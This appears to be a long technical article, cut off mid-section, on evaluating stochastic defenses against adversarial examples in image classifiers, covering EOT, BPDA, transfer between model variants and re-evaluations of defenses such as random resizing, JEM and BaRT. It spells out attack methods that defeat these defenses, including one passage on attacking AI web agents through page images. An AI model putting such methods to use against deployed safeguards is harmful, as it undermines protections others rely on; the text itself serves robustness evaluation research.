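# Reusing adversarial examples across related models to evaluate stochastic defenses

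## Adversarial examples, random defenses and what reuse can show

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For example, adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a cat can make a classifier label it "dog", even though a person sees no difference. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, researchers usually let the attacker shift each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its full range. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Ordinary networks have almost none. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) reports that a normally trained network had 95.1% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images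 and 0% under attack.

A stochastic defense makes random choices each time the model runs, such as resizing the image by a random amount, adding noise, or picking one of several networks. A draw is one setting of those choices, and a model with its draw held fixed is deterministic. Defenders hope that an attacker who cannot predict the draw cannot tailor an adversarial example to it.

Randomness makes a defense more work to evaluate. The attack has to succeed across many random draws, and the defense tends to come in several versions, with different noise strengths or training seeds, for example. To save work, evaluators often craft adversarial examples on one version, the source model, and test them on the others, the target models. An example transfers if it succeeds on a model other than the one it was crafted on. How informative the test is depends a good deal on whether the examples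 transfer.

### How the attacks work

Evaluators normally give the attacker white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's architecture, weights and defense. For stochastic defenses, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) assume in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that the attacker knows the distribution of the random draws but not which draw the defense will use.

The workhorse attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point within the budget and computes the gradient of the loss $L$, a number that grows as the model gets more wrong, with respect to the pixels. Then it takes a small step uphill and clips the result back into the budget. With a per-pixel budget, a correct label $y$ and a step size $\alpha$, one step is

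$$x_{i+1} = \text{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big).$$

On a stochastic defense this gradient changes with every draw, and a step that helps under one draw may hurt under the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages it out. The method comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, who wanted physical objects that fool a classifier from any angle and so optimized over random poses, lighting and camera noise. Their 3D-printed turtle came out as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. A year later Athalye, Carlini and Wagner turned the method on defenses that randomize themselves. With $f_r$ for the classifier under draw $r$, and $n$ independent draws $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the calculation is

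$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_x L\big(f_{r_k}(x), y\big).$$

The attacker feeds this average into PGD in place of the gradient from a single draw.

The 2018 paper also introduced the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for components that have no usable gradient, such as JPEG compression. The attacker runs the real component on the forward pass (when the model computes its answer) and replaces it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass (when the gradient flows back to the pixels). If the component's output is close to its input, the approximation can be the identity function.

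Both tools address gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but misleading gradients keep the attack from finding them. Athalye and colleagues found it in seven of nine defenses from a 2018 machine-learning conference, and broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. One symptom they listed is directly relevant to reuse, namely that attacks that ignore the target's gradients do better than attacks that follow them. This should never happen, because a white-box attacker can submit the transferred examples too. So if examples from a sibling model beat a direct attack on the same target, the direct attack is flawed.

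Evaluators who want a standard test mostly use AutoAttack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built it from two PGD variants that set their own step size; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label; and Square Attack, which searches at random and needs no gradients. AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 deterministic models. For stochastic defenses, they averaged 20 gradients per step and scored over five runs. They judged FAB unsuitable for these defenses because its examples are so close to the decision boundary that a small variation in the classifier is likely to make them fail.

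### Four kinds of sibling

Sibling models are versions of one model that differ in a defense component, a random draw, a configuration or a training seed. The type of difference matters because the attack on the source model did not account for it.

An oblivious attack takes no account of the defense: the attacker creates adversarial examples on an undefended classifier, then uses them against the same classifier with a defense in front of it. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, ran this attack against their own defense, which moves each image towards a more realistic one in 1,500 small noisy steps before classifying it. PGD examples created on the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier reduced its accuracy to 0%, while the defended version kept 78.91%, compared with 84.12% on clean images. When they attacked through the defense with BPDA and EOT, its accuracy fell to 54.90%.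 They had described the first test as relatively easy to pass, and relying on it alone would have overestimated robust accuracy by at least 24 points.

An attacker can freeze one random draw of the defense and attack the resulting deterministic model, and the evaluator then scores the adversarial examples under a new draw. Sitawarin and colleagues pointed out that any white-box attack on a random-transformation defense works this way. The defense is in effect an ensemble of infinitely many networks, and the attacker works on the few that are drawn and hopes the attack transfers to the rest. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) makes the same argument about EOT for defenses that clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. It measured only marginally higher correlation for EOT gradients than for gradients from separate fixed draws.

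A single label can hide the difference between these two relations. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) used a "fixed randomness" attack on its own defense, which switches at random between paths through a network, and on several rivals. For its own defense, the attacker froze one path, which tests transfer between draws. For the rivals, which use noise or dropout, the attacker removed the random module, which tests transfer from an undefended model. The paper reports both under the same name and in the same charts, so the comparison between the defenses is less even than it looks.

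Configurations are settings of a single defense, such as zero, one or ten cleaning steps. Training runs share architecture, data and recipe but use different random seeds, so their weights all differ even though their components are the same. What related models have in common can strongly affect how well adversarial examples transfer between them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports less transfer between models after its authors made the models' input spaces less alike.

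Reusing examples also differs from reusing an attack procedure, where the evaluator takes code that broke an earlier defense and runs it afresh on the new one, using the new model's gradients. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defenses they examined, almost all of which had come with tests against "adaptive" attacks. Defenders had often reused an attack on an older defense without considering how to adapt it. Reusing a procedure saves thought, but the attack may fail because its loss function suits another defense, whereas stored examples save computation but may fail simply because nobody optimized them against the new model.

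### What a transferred set can prove

The accuracy of a stochastic classifier on one input $x'$ with correct label $y$ is its chance of a right answer:

$$a(x') = \Pr_r[f_r(x') = y].$$

If the defense pools many draws into each prediction, $r$ stands for the whole bundle. Robust accuracy $R$ takes the worst allowed change $\delta$ for each of $m$ test inputs and averages:

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} a(x_i + \delta).$$

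The attacker chooses $\delta$ before the random draw. An attacker who saw the draw first could tailor $\delta$ to it, which could only lower accuracy. So an evaluator who attacks one frozen draw and scores on that same draw measures robustness to a stronger attacker than the one in the definition.

Now take any set of changes $\delta'_1, \dots, \delta'_m$ from any source model at all. If each stays within the budget, then $a(x_i + \delta'_i)$ is one of the values over which the minimum runs, and it cannot lie below the minimum. Averaging gives

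$$R \le \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(x_i + \delta'_i).$$

Accuracy on a set of adversarial examples is an upper bound on robust accuracy, wherever the examples came from. If a transferred set reduces the target's accuracy to 10%, robust accuracy is at most 10%, give or take sampling error, even if the evaluator never computed a gradient on the target. If accuracy stays at 80%, the true value could be anywhere from zero to 80%. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to show that a defense can be bypassed, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A full attack, one optimized directly on the target defense including its randomness, also gives only an upper bound, though it tends to be closer to the true value. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, which only some defenses allow.

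Reusing adversarial examples across the JEM models failed in one evaluation and succeeded in another. JEM, the defense in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019), uses one network to classify images and score how realistic they are. Before classifying an input, it can apply noisy refinement steps that move it towards more realistic images. JEM-0, JEM-1 and JEM-10 take zero, one and ten steps. The 2019 paper tested examples from JEM-0 on JEM-1 and JEM-10, reported that they "do not transfer well", and concluded that refinement can correct adversarial perturbations. A few months later, Croce and Hein attacked JEM-0 again with five restarts and reused the resulting examples on the other two models. They did not average over random draws because they judged that the randomness had little influence. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, accuracy was 8.15% for JEM-1 and 9.92% for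 JEM-10, compared with 41.8% and 47.6% in the original evaluation.

The source and target models were the same as in the 2019 test, but the outcome was the opposite. The difference was probably in how far the examples sat from the decision boundary. The 2019 attack searched for the smallest change that worked on JEM-0, which leaves an example barely across the boundary, where a single noisy step can push it back. Croce and Hein's PGD variants kept raising the loss within the full perturbation budget. The failed transfer in 2019 was a result of the examples used and is very weak evidence about JEM-10.

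In the newer figures, accuracy rises with refinement, from 6.36% for JEM-0 to 8.15% and then 9.92%. This does not show that refinement adds even a little robustness, because the adversarial examples were tuned to JEM-0 and should reduce its accuracy most. Accuracy could rise this way even if a full attack would break all three models equally. Each figure is a valid upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, but the bounds are not equally tight, so they cannot be used to rank the models.

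### One draw, a vote, or ten tries

A stochastic classifier can be right on an input in one run and wrong on it in the next, so the evaluator needs a rule for how to count that input. Suppose that after an attack three inputs have $a$ = 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and that all wrong answers on a given input are the same class.

| Chance of a correct answer on one draw | Majority vote over many draws | Ten correct answers in a row |
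|---|---|---|
| 90% | correct | 34.9% |
| 40% | wrong | 0.01% |
| 10% | wrong | practically 0% |
| **Average: 46.7%** | **33.3%** | **11.6%** |

A deterministic model that gets one of the three inputs right scores 33.3% in every column. The random model scores higher on single draws, the same under a vote, and far lower when the attacker may try ten times. Robust accuracy should therefore be reported with its scoring rule, because the rule can change which model scores higher.

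The right rule depends on how the model will be deployed. Hill and colleagues argue for pooled predictions because, with one draw or even the 10 to 30 used in earlier evaluations, a defense can by chance misclassify an image that it gets right on average. They therefore averaged class scores over about 150 draws, which is fair if the deployed system also pools that many. If the system instead answers each query from one draw, an attacker can exploit those chance misses. Submitting the same input $N$ times produces at least one miss with probability $1 - a^N$, where $a$ is the probability that a single draw classifies the input correctly. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem the "Nag Factor".

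The attacker's goal barely changes between a single draw and repeated tries. Since $a^{10}$ increases with $a$, the perturbation that is worst for the defense on one draw is also worst on ten. Sitawarin and colleagues nonetheless expect the best attack to look very different from EOT when a single miss among the draws counts as success. They may be right in practice, because EOT raises an average loss, which is only a proxy for $a$.

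Whatever the selection rule, the draws used to select an example must not also be used to score it. Suppose an input has $a$ = 0.9 and a useless attack never changes that number. If the attack checks its current example on one draw at each of 100 steps and stops at the first misclassification, it will report success with probability $1 - 0.9^{100}$, which is above 99.99%, even though $a$ is still 0.9. Accuracy measured on the selection draws is therefore biased low and can fall below the true robust accuracy, so it is no longer a valid upper bound. Measuring accuracy on fresh draws restores the bound.

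Sitawarin and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a defense that applies random image transformations, using Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Accuracy was 77.34% when they counted an image as broken if the model missed it even once during the attack, and 85.46% when they rescored the finished examples ten times with new random seeds. Stopping at the first miss also left the examples weak. Their own attack, which kept targeting the average over random draws, lowered accuracy to 6.34%. The 77.34% figure therefore overestimated the defense's robustness by 71 points, even though counting a single miss as a failure was unfair to the defense.

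When Athalye and colleagues introduced EOT in 2017, they already separated choosing an adversarial example from scoring it. For their simulated 3D objects, they chose among candidate textures using 100 held-out random transformations, then scored the chosen texture on another 100 sampled poses. They scored each flat image on 1,000 random transformations.

### What reuse saves

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 images and ten sibling variants, and runs PGD for 100 steps with 20 draws per step. Attacking one variant takes 1,000 × 100 × 20 = 2 million gradient computations, so attacking all ten takes 20 million. With reuse, the evaluator attacks only one variant and classifies the stored examples on the other nine. At 100 fresh draws per example, this takes 9 × 1,000 × 100 = 900,000 forward passes. Each takes less compute than a gradient computation, which needs a forward and a backward pass. Attacking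 all ten variants would also require these forward passes for scoring, so reuse saves 18 million gradient computations with no added scoring.

Scoring can also take fewer forward passes if the evaluator only wants average single-draw accuracy. One fresh draw per image estimates that average with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points over 1,000 images, so scoring nine variants takes 9,000 forward passes. The hundred draws per image are useful under a majority vote or a repeated-attempts rule, where the accuracy on each image matters.

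Real evaluations can take much more computation than this. Accuracy under Sitawarin and colleagues' attack took more than a thousand steps to level off. At ten draws per step, 1,000 images would take over 10 million gradient computations for a single variant. In Hill and colleagues' defense, every draw involves 1,500 refinement steps before the classifier runs. The 2019 evaluation of JEM covered only 300 images, and it used five draws instead of ten because JEM-10 was so slow.

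The other obvious way to save compute is to use fewer draws, but this is risky. *DRIFT* (2025) reports PGD attacks on a stochastic defense with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. Going from 5 to 20 draws lowered robust accuracy by 5.82 points at a budget of 1/255 and by about 19 points at budgets from 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, going from 10 to 20 draws still lowered it by 6.34 points, so 20 may well not have been enough. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, however, reports no significant gain beyond 10 draws. The evaluator therefore has to raise the number of draws for each defense until accuracy stops falling.

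Reuse frees up computation for a stronger attack on the source model. Ten ordinary attacks take 20 million gradient computations, which is enough for one attack with 200 draws per step, or one with 1,000 steps at 20 draws per step. Judging by JEM, a stronger attack on the source can produce examples that fool the next sibling model when those from a weaker attack fail.

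## Random resizing and other random image transformations

A defender can add randomness without retraining the classifier by randomly altering each image before the classifier processes it. In an early and influential test of such a defense, most adversarial examples did not transfer easily between random draws, even though all draws share the same weights and differ only in a small change to the image.

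### Random resizing and its three source models

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, proposed two random steps for networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The defense enlarges a 299 × 299 image to a random size $s$ between 299 and 330 pixels. It then places the result at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame and fills the rest with zeros. An image of size $s$ fits in $(332-s)^2$ positions, so the number of patterns is

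$$\sum_{s=299}^{330}(332-s)^2 = 12{,}528.$$

Each random draw selects one transformation pattern. Across four networks, the defense reduced accuracy on clean images by at most 2.7 percentage points. Xie and colleagues also entered it in a 2017 competition, combined with an adversarially trained network (one whose training data included adversarial examples). The combination scored 0.924 and came second of 107 entries, while the adversarially trained network alone scored 0.773.

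They acknowledged that the strongest attack would consider every pattern, but called this "computationally impossible". Instead they created adversarial examples on three deterministic source models (confusingly, their paper calls these "target models"). The first was the undefended network. The second used a single fixed pattern, with the image at its original size in the center of the frame. The third combined 21 fixed patterns: four sizes, each placed in the four corners and the center, plus one size that fills the frame.

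The evaluation used three attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step that changes each pixel by the maximum allowed amount, here 2, 5 or 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack trades off the size of the change against how reliably the model misclassifies the image. The test set was 5,000 images that all four networks classified correctly, cut to 500 for the 21-pattern attack because it takes so much computation.

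Each cell below gives the accuracy of the randomized defense, in percent, on examples from the undefended network / one pattern / 21 patterns.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-v2-101 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 65.1 / 63.8 / 41.2 | 71.8 / 70.1 / 44.9 | 81.0 / 83.4 / 74.3 | 95.7 / 96.4 / 88.9 |
| FGSM, ε = 5 | 54.5 / 53.9 / 34.0 | 54.3 / 52.3 / 29.7 | 74.1 / 78.2 / 67.3 | 94.5 / 95.4 / 87.5 |
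| FGSM, ε = 10 | 52.4 / 51.8 / 32.8 | 46.1 / 43.8 / 21.7 | 71.3 / 75.6 / 64.5 | 94.3 / 95.2 / 87.9 |
| DeepFool | 98.3 / 98.2 / 81.3 | 97.7 / 97.8 / 80.5 | 98.2 / 98.4 / 69.4 | 99.1 / 99.2 / 93.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.9 / 97.4 / 62.9 | 97.1 / 97.0 / 74.3 | 97.7 / 97.9 / 68.3 | 98.8 / 99.1 / 86.1 |

DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner reduced accuracy to at most 5.8% on the models used to generate the adversarial examples. Examples generated on the undefended network almost never fooled the defense, and using a single fixed pattern did not help. Using the 21 patterns made the attacks more effective, but the defense still kept 63% to 86% accuracy against Carlini–Wagner. Xie and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples rarely transfer between patterns.

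Surprisingly, FGSM transferred best, although it is by far the weakest attack on a known model. Xie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which an attack with many steps adapts its perturbation to the exact source network. Another likely reason is that DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses the boundary, as the original JEM attack did. An experiment in their appendix supports this second reason by replacing the resizing with a random change in brightness, a change already used in training. On Inception-v3, this raised accuracy on DeepFool examples from 0% to 79.4%, but accuracy on FGSM examples (ε = 2) only from 33.2% to 34.9%. This suggests that most of the DeepFool examples were barely adversarial, since the network had learned to ignore such changes in brightness.

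Xie and colleagues also tested the smallest possible resizing, from 330 to 331 pixels. Inception-v3 had 2.6% accuracy on Carlini–Wagner examples generated against it, and 97.8% after the examples were enlarged by one pixel. The target in this test had no randomness. It was an ordinary Inception-v3 with one fixed enlargement in front, and a direct attack on it would presumably have succeeded just as it did on the source. Xie and colleagues took the result as evidence that resizing works as a defense, but it is better read as showing that transfer can fail almost completely between two models that are both defenseless.

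### Why 21 patterns were too few

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, repeated the 21-pattern attack on 1,000 random ImageNet images at ε = 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. The randomized model kept 36% accuracy. They then attacked the expected loss over the defense's randomness by drawing a new random pattern at every step and following the gradient for that pattern, which reduced accuracy to 1%.

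Their explanation is that the 21-pattern examples may have overfitted to those patterns, much as a classifier can memorize its training data. Resizing and shifting an image changes how its pixels line up with the network's filters. An attack on a fixed set of patterns can therefore use details that work for only one alignment, and nothing in its objective discourages this. If the pattern changes at every step, such details help once and are then lost, while changes that work under most patterns accumulate.

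The figures from Xie and colleagues fit this account. On Inception-v3, accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack was 1.1% on the single source pattern and 97.4% on random patterns, a gap of 96 points. With 21 source patterns, the gap was 62 points. FGSM, which takes one step and has little chance to overfit, had a gap of only 2 to 4 points with the 21 patterns.

The 21 patterns were also a poor sample of the defense. They include a size of 331 pixels, which the defense never uses. Most of the others put the image in a corner, whereas the defense usually puts it somewhere between the corners. If all sizes are equally likely, and all positions are equally likely for a given size, the defense uses one of the 21 patterns about once in 350 draws.

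The better attack, which samples a pattern at each step, takes one gradient computation per step, while attacking 21 fixed patterns together takes 21. The attacker can therefore take 21 steps on fresh patterns with the computation that the fixed-pattern attack uses for one. Xie and colleagues had ruled out the better attack as impossible, but it only required sampling the patterns, not enumerating them.

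Uesato and colleagues conclude that a model with no robustness can have any accuracy on transferred examples between zero and its clean accuracy, depending on how similar the source model is. Their other experiments come close to both ends of that range. On examples from an undefended network, a model that compresses its inputs with JPEG was 15% accurate, and a model that cleans its inputs with a trained denoiser was 75% accurate. Direct attacks reduced both to 0%. The denoiser had won the 2017 competition, so direct attacks reduced the competition's top two defenses to 1% accuracy or less.

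Transferred examples may not rank defenses consistently. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) tested several random preprocessing defenses on examples made against undefended ImageNet networks. Against FGSM, adding random noise and then smoothing the image kept 53.4% accuracy, while taking a vote over 10,000 random points around the image kept 34.7%. Against a Carlini–Wagner attack, the vote did better, with 79% accuracy compared with 70% for noise and smoothing. Attacks that used BPDA and EOT defeated both defenses.

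### Longer attacks in place of EOT

After these results, evaluators began treating EOT as the standard way to attack a random defense. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) asked whether EOT was necessary in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. In the published code of the EOT attacks that had broken five stochastic defenses, they reduced the number of draws per step to one and otherwise changed only settings such as the number of steps and the step size. The defenses were random input transformations by Guo and colleagues, random resizing by Xie and colleagues, random pruning of a network's activations by Dhillon and colleagues, and two later defenses, one by Xiao and colleagues and one by Roth and colleagues.

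| Defense | EOT attack: steps × draws, step size | Success | One draw per step: steps, step size | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo | 1,000 × 30, 0.1 | 100% | 1,000, 0.001 | 99.0% |
| Xie | 1,000 × 30, 0.1 | 100% | 200, 0.1 | 100% |
| Dhillon | 500 × 10, 0.1 | 100% | 500, 0.1 | 100% |
| Xiao | 100 × 1,000, 0.01 | 100% | 40,000, 0.1/255 | 98.4% |
| Roth | 100 × 40, 0.2/255 | 100% | 4,000, 0.1/255 | 96.1% |

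For random resizing, the attack needed 200 gradient computations instead of 30,000. Gao and colleagues summarize the table as showing that EOT is unnecessary if the attack runs for more steps with a smaller step size, but that describes only the Xiao and Roth rows. The attack on Guo's defense took smaller steps but not more of them, the attack on Dhillon's changed neither, and the attack on random resizing took fewer steps of the same size. The original attacks on Dhillon's defense and random resizing had used far more draws than they needed.

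The attack without EOT still uses one fresh random draw at each step, like that of Uesato and colleagues. The single-pattern attack by Xie and colleagues used the same pattern at every step, and the defense kept over 97% accuracy against the Carlini–Wagner version on Inception-v3. The attacks differ in other ways too, but changing the pattern at each step probably mattered most.

To see why a long attack can do the averaging by itself, consider one pixel. Suppose its gradient is positive in a share $p$ of draws, and PGD's step size $\alpha$ is so small that the image hardly changes over $k$ steps. The pixel then moves by

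$$\alpha k(2p-1) \quad \text{on average, with a random scatter of} \quad 2\alpha\sqrt{k\,p(1-p)}.$$

The movement grows with $k$ and the scatter only with $\sqrt{k}$, so the movement is larger once

$$k > \frac{4p(1-p)}{(2p-1)^2}.$$

If 60% of random draws agree on which direction to move a pixel, the randomness takes 24 steps to average out. If only 51% agree, it takes about 2,500. An attack of ordinary length can therefore average out weak randomness but not strong randomness. The steps also have to be small relative to the budget. If a single step can carry the pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other, each step erases the previous ones.

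Gao and colleagues found results consistent with this when they compared attacks using the same number of gradient computations. Against random rotations of up to 90 degrees either way, 10 steps with 5 draws and 50 steps with 1 draw both succeeded on every image. They also tested randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to the image, and measured how often an attack could force a chosen wrong label. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5 (pixels run from 0 to 1), 100 steps with 10 draws succeeded on 40.3% of images, while 1,000 steps with 1 draw succeeded on 34.8%. So EOT is worth the extra computation per step when the randomness is strong. This may be partly because EOT averages the gradients before taking the sign, so a draw with a large gradient counts for more than one with a small gradient.

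### What retraining does to the differences between draws

Strong random transformations reduce accuracy, so defenders usually retrain the classifier on transformed images. Gao and colleagues argue that this retraining undoes the defense. They call a classifier invariant if its output is the same for every random draw of the transformation, and show that, under their assumptions, robustness falls as invariance rises.

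Their toy example has two classes of numbers, centered on +1 and −1 with standard deviation 1. The classifier predicts the class from the number's sign. The defense adds random noise with mean 1, and retraining teaches the classifier to subtract that 1. The table shows the results of their formulas for noise with standard deviation 1 and an attacker who can shift each number by 0.5.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | Robust accuracy over all inputs |
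|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random noise | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random noise, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness as in the middle column, where the noise brings a small gain that retraining and voting remove. The last column counts all inputs, and there the noise always lowered robust accuracy. The middle column shows a gain because it leaves out inputs that the noisy classifier already got wrong before any attack.

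Invariance also affects whether adversarial examples can be reused. If a classifier gave the same answer under every draw, an adversarial example made on one draw would work on all of them, and so would one made on the undefended model. Retraining on transformed images should therefore improve transfer between draws, but this isn't guaranteed, because the network learns to ignore the transformation on ordinary images and not necessarily on adversarial ones. The DeepFool examples that failed after a change in brightness illustrate this.

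### Many transformations at once

Raff and colleagues published the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) defense in 2019. It applies a random selection of image transformations, including noise, blurring, color changes, cropping and JPEG compression, in random order. Raff and colleagues reported robust accuracy 24 times that of earlier defenses.

Sitawarin and colleagues showed that part of BaRT's apparent robustness was an artifact of the BPDA attack used to evaluate it. They tested on Imagenette with a BaRT model they rebuilt, since the original code was not public. The attack trained a small network to approximate each transformation and took gradients through that network. The approximations were often poor. Each output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the network could not reproduce a crop that moves parts of the image much further. Sitawarin and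 colleagues compared three attacks at ε = 16/255, all using EOT. The original attack left BaRT with 52.3% accuracy, treating every transformation as if it did nothing during the backward pass left 36.5%, and using exact gradients wherever they exist, with BPDA only elsewhere, left 25.2%.

Sitawarin and colleagues then built a stronger defense of the same type, using only transformations with usable gradients. They chose from 33 transformations and tuned the strengths of those they used to maximize accuracy under attack. On Imagenette, PGD with ordinary EOT reduced the defense's accuracy from 89.0% on clean images to 70.8%, while their own attack reduced it to 6.3%. These results are for the tuned defense, not BaRT itself.

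They made three changes to the attack:

- **The loss.** Instead of averaging losses over the draws, as ordinary EOT does, the new attack averages the network's raw class scores, then maximizes the gap between the highest wrong class and the correct one. The resulting gradients vary less from one sample of draws to the next.
- **The gradient.** The network has shortcut connections that skip some of its layers. The attack halves the gradient that flows through the skipped layers, which gives more weight to the shortcuts. Other researchers had devised this trick to make examples transfer between different networks.
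- **The momentum.** Instead of following only the latest gradient, the attack follows a combination of running sums of past gradients, each of which forgets old gradients at a different rate.

Momentum made the largest difference. Without the new loss, it reduced accuracy to 23%, though slowly. The new loss and modified gradient without momentum reduced it to only 51%. This is consistent with long attacks averaging out weak randomness, because momentum lets an attack average over past steps as well as over the draws in the current one. With 10 draws per step and a running sum that keeps 90% of its value each time, each step effectively pools around 100 draws while computing only 10 new ones.

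Sitawarin and colleagues saw the attack as a case of transfer between random draws, so they tried four techniques from research on transfer between networks. Only the change to the gradient helped consistently, and the other three made the attack weaker. One of those three was a different form of momentum, so momentum does not always help and its settings matter.

The size of the improvement also depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, at ε = 8/255, the ordinary EOT attack reduced accuracy from 81.1% to 33.8%, and the new attack reduced it to 29.9%. An evaluator who had checked EOT on CIFAR-10 would therefore have had little warning that it could leave accuracy 64 points higher than the new attack did on Imagenette.

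### One path through a switching network

In all of these defenses, the draws share one set of weights. Hierarchical Random Switching (HRS) instead switches between different weights, so it is a second, harder test of examples made on a single draw. It splits a network into blocks, gives each block several versions called channels, and picks one channel per block at random for every input. Two blocks of 30 channels each give 900 possible paths. Each channel starts training from its own random weights, so different paths can have different weaknesses.

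*Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* reports that adversarial examples made on one fixed path were less successful on CIFAR-10 than those made by running ordinary PGD on the randomly switching model. Neither attack averaged gradients within a step. As with random resizing, a source that keeps one draw produces worse examples than one that redraws at every step, for the same amount of computation.

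The corresponding test on the rival defenses gave the opposite result. Against activation pruning, dropout and added noise, examples made with the random module removed worked about as well as EOT examples and needed only a tenth of the gradient computations. According to the paper, this is because all variants of these defenses are small departures from one base model, which can therefore stand in for all of them. HRS has no single path that is similarly close to all the others.

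HRS looked strong in these tests. At 8/255, ordinary PGD forced a chosen wrong label in 51.1% of cases, compared with 100% on the other random defenses. EOT with 10 draws added little. However, the success rates on HRS would be higher if any wrong label counted.

The step size is a bigger concern. The paper gives it as 0.1, and its formulas use pixel values between 0 and 1, where a budget of 8/255 is about 0.03. If the step size is on that scale, every step could move a pixel across its whole allowed range and erase the steps before it. The attack would then have lacked the averaging over steps that broke the random resizing of Xie and colleagues with little computation. There seems to be no published re-evaluation with smaller steps, so how robust HRS is remains unclear.

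### Re-evaluations since 2024

Newer versions of these defenses have had similar results. "Ensemble everything everywhere" applies random transformations at several resolutions and combines predictions from different layers of the network. The original paper claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, based partly on AutoAttack. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a stronger attack adapted to the defense and concludes that the defense is not highly robust.

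In a 2025 comparison on two networks, *DRIFT* reports less than 10% accuracy for BaRT under PGD and AutoAttack adapted to the defense, compared with more than 50% for the new defense that the paper proposes. A low score for BaRT makes the new defense look better, but it agrees with what Sitawarin and colleagues found. The figure for the new defense is more doubtful, because attacks on it were still improving at 20 draws per step.

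*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) compares an oblivious attack with an adaptive one on AI agents that view web-shop pages as images. Against a defense that adds random noise, accuracy was 39.6% under the oblivious attack and 12.1% under the adaptive one, scored on fresh noise. Against JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% under the oblivious attack and 8.3% under the adaptive one. The sample was only 60 pages, but the differences are large. The adaptive attack used just two noise draws per step, so a longer or better-averaged attack might lower the 12.1% further. The evaluation also sensibly reused the oblivious examples, counting whichever attack did the most damage on each page.

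Random resizing is still used both as a defense and as a test. *MOAT* (2026) uses it to protect image models from attacks that make them run slower, and argues that the randomness would force an attacker to use EOT, which would take much more computation. Gao and colleagues broke the resizing defense of Xie and colleagues with 200 gradient computations and no EOT. Their result makes MOAT's argument about computation look weak, but it doesn't settle whether MOAT's defense works, because MOAT also relies on components without gradients and faces an attacker with a different goal.

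Researchers who develop transferable attacks also use random resizing and padding as a standard target. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025), two existing attacks that made their examples on Inception-v3 succeeded against this defense only 8.0% and 12.0% of the time. These rates are useful for comparing attacks that have no access to the target, but they overstate the defense's robustness, since Uesato and colleagues had reduced its accuracy to 1% seven years earlier.

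## Mixup Inference, ME-Net and attacks made on the undefended model

Making adversarial examples on the undefended model takes the least computation of any kind of reuse, because the evaluator never runs the defense during the attack. But these oblivious attacks can badly overstate a defense's robustness. Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated two stochastic defenses whose original evaluations relied partly on oblivious attacks. Attacking through the defense lowered accuracy by about 20 points more than the oblivious attack for one defense, and by about 60 points more for the other.

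### Mixup Inference

Mixup is a training method in which a network learns from blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion. For a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog, the correct output is 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Mixup Inference*, turned the same operation into a defense. To classify an image $x$, it works as follows:

1. Pick a clean image $s_k$ at random. In the version discussed here, it comes from a class other than the one the network predicts for $x$.
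2. Blend the two images, $\tilde{x}_k = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)s_k$, with $\lambda$ = 0.6.
3. Run the network on the blend.
4. Repeat with 15 to 30 random images and average the outputs.

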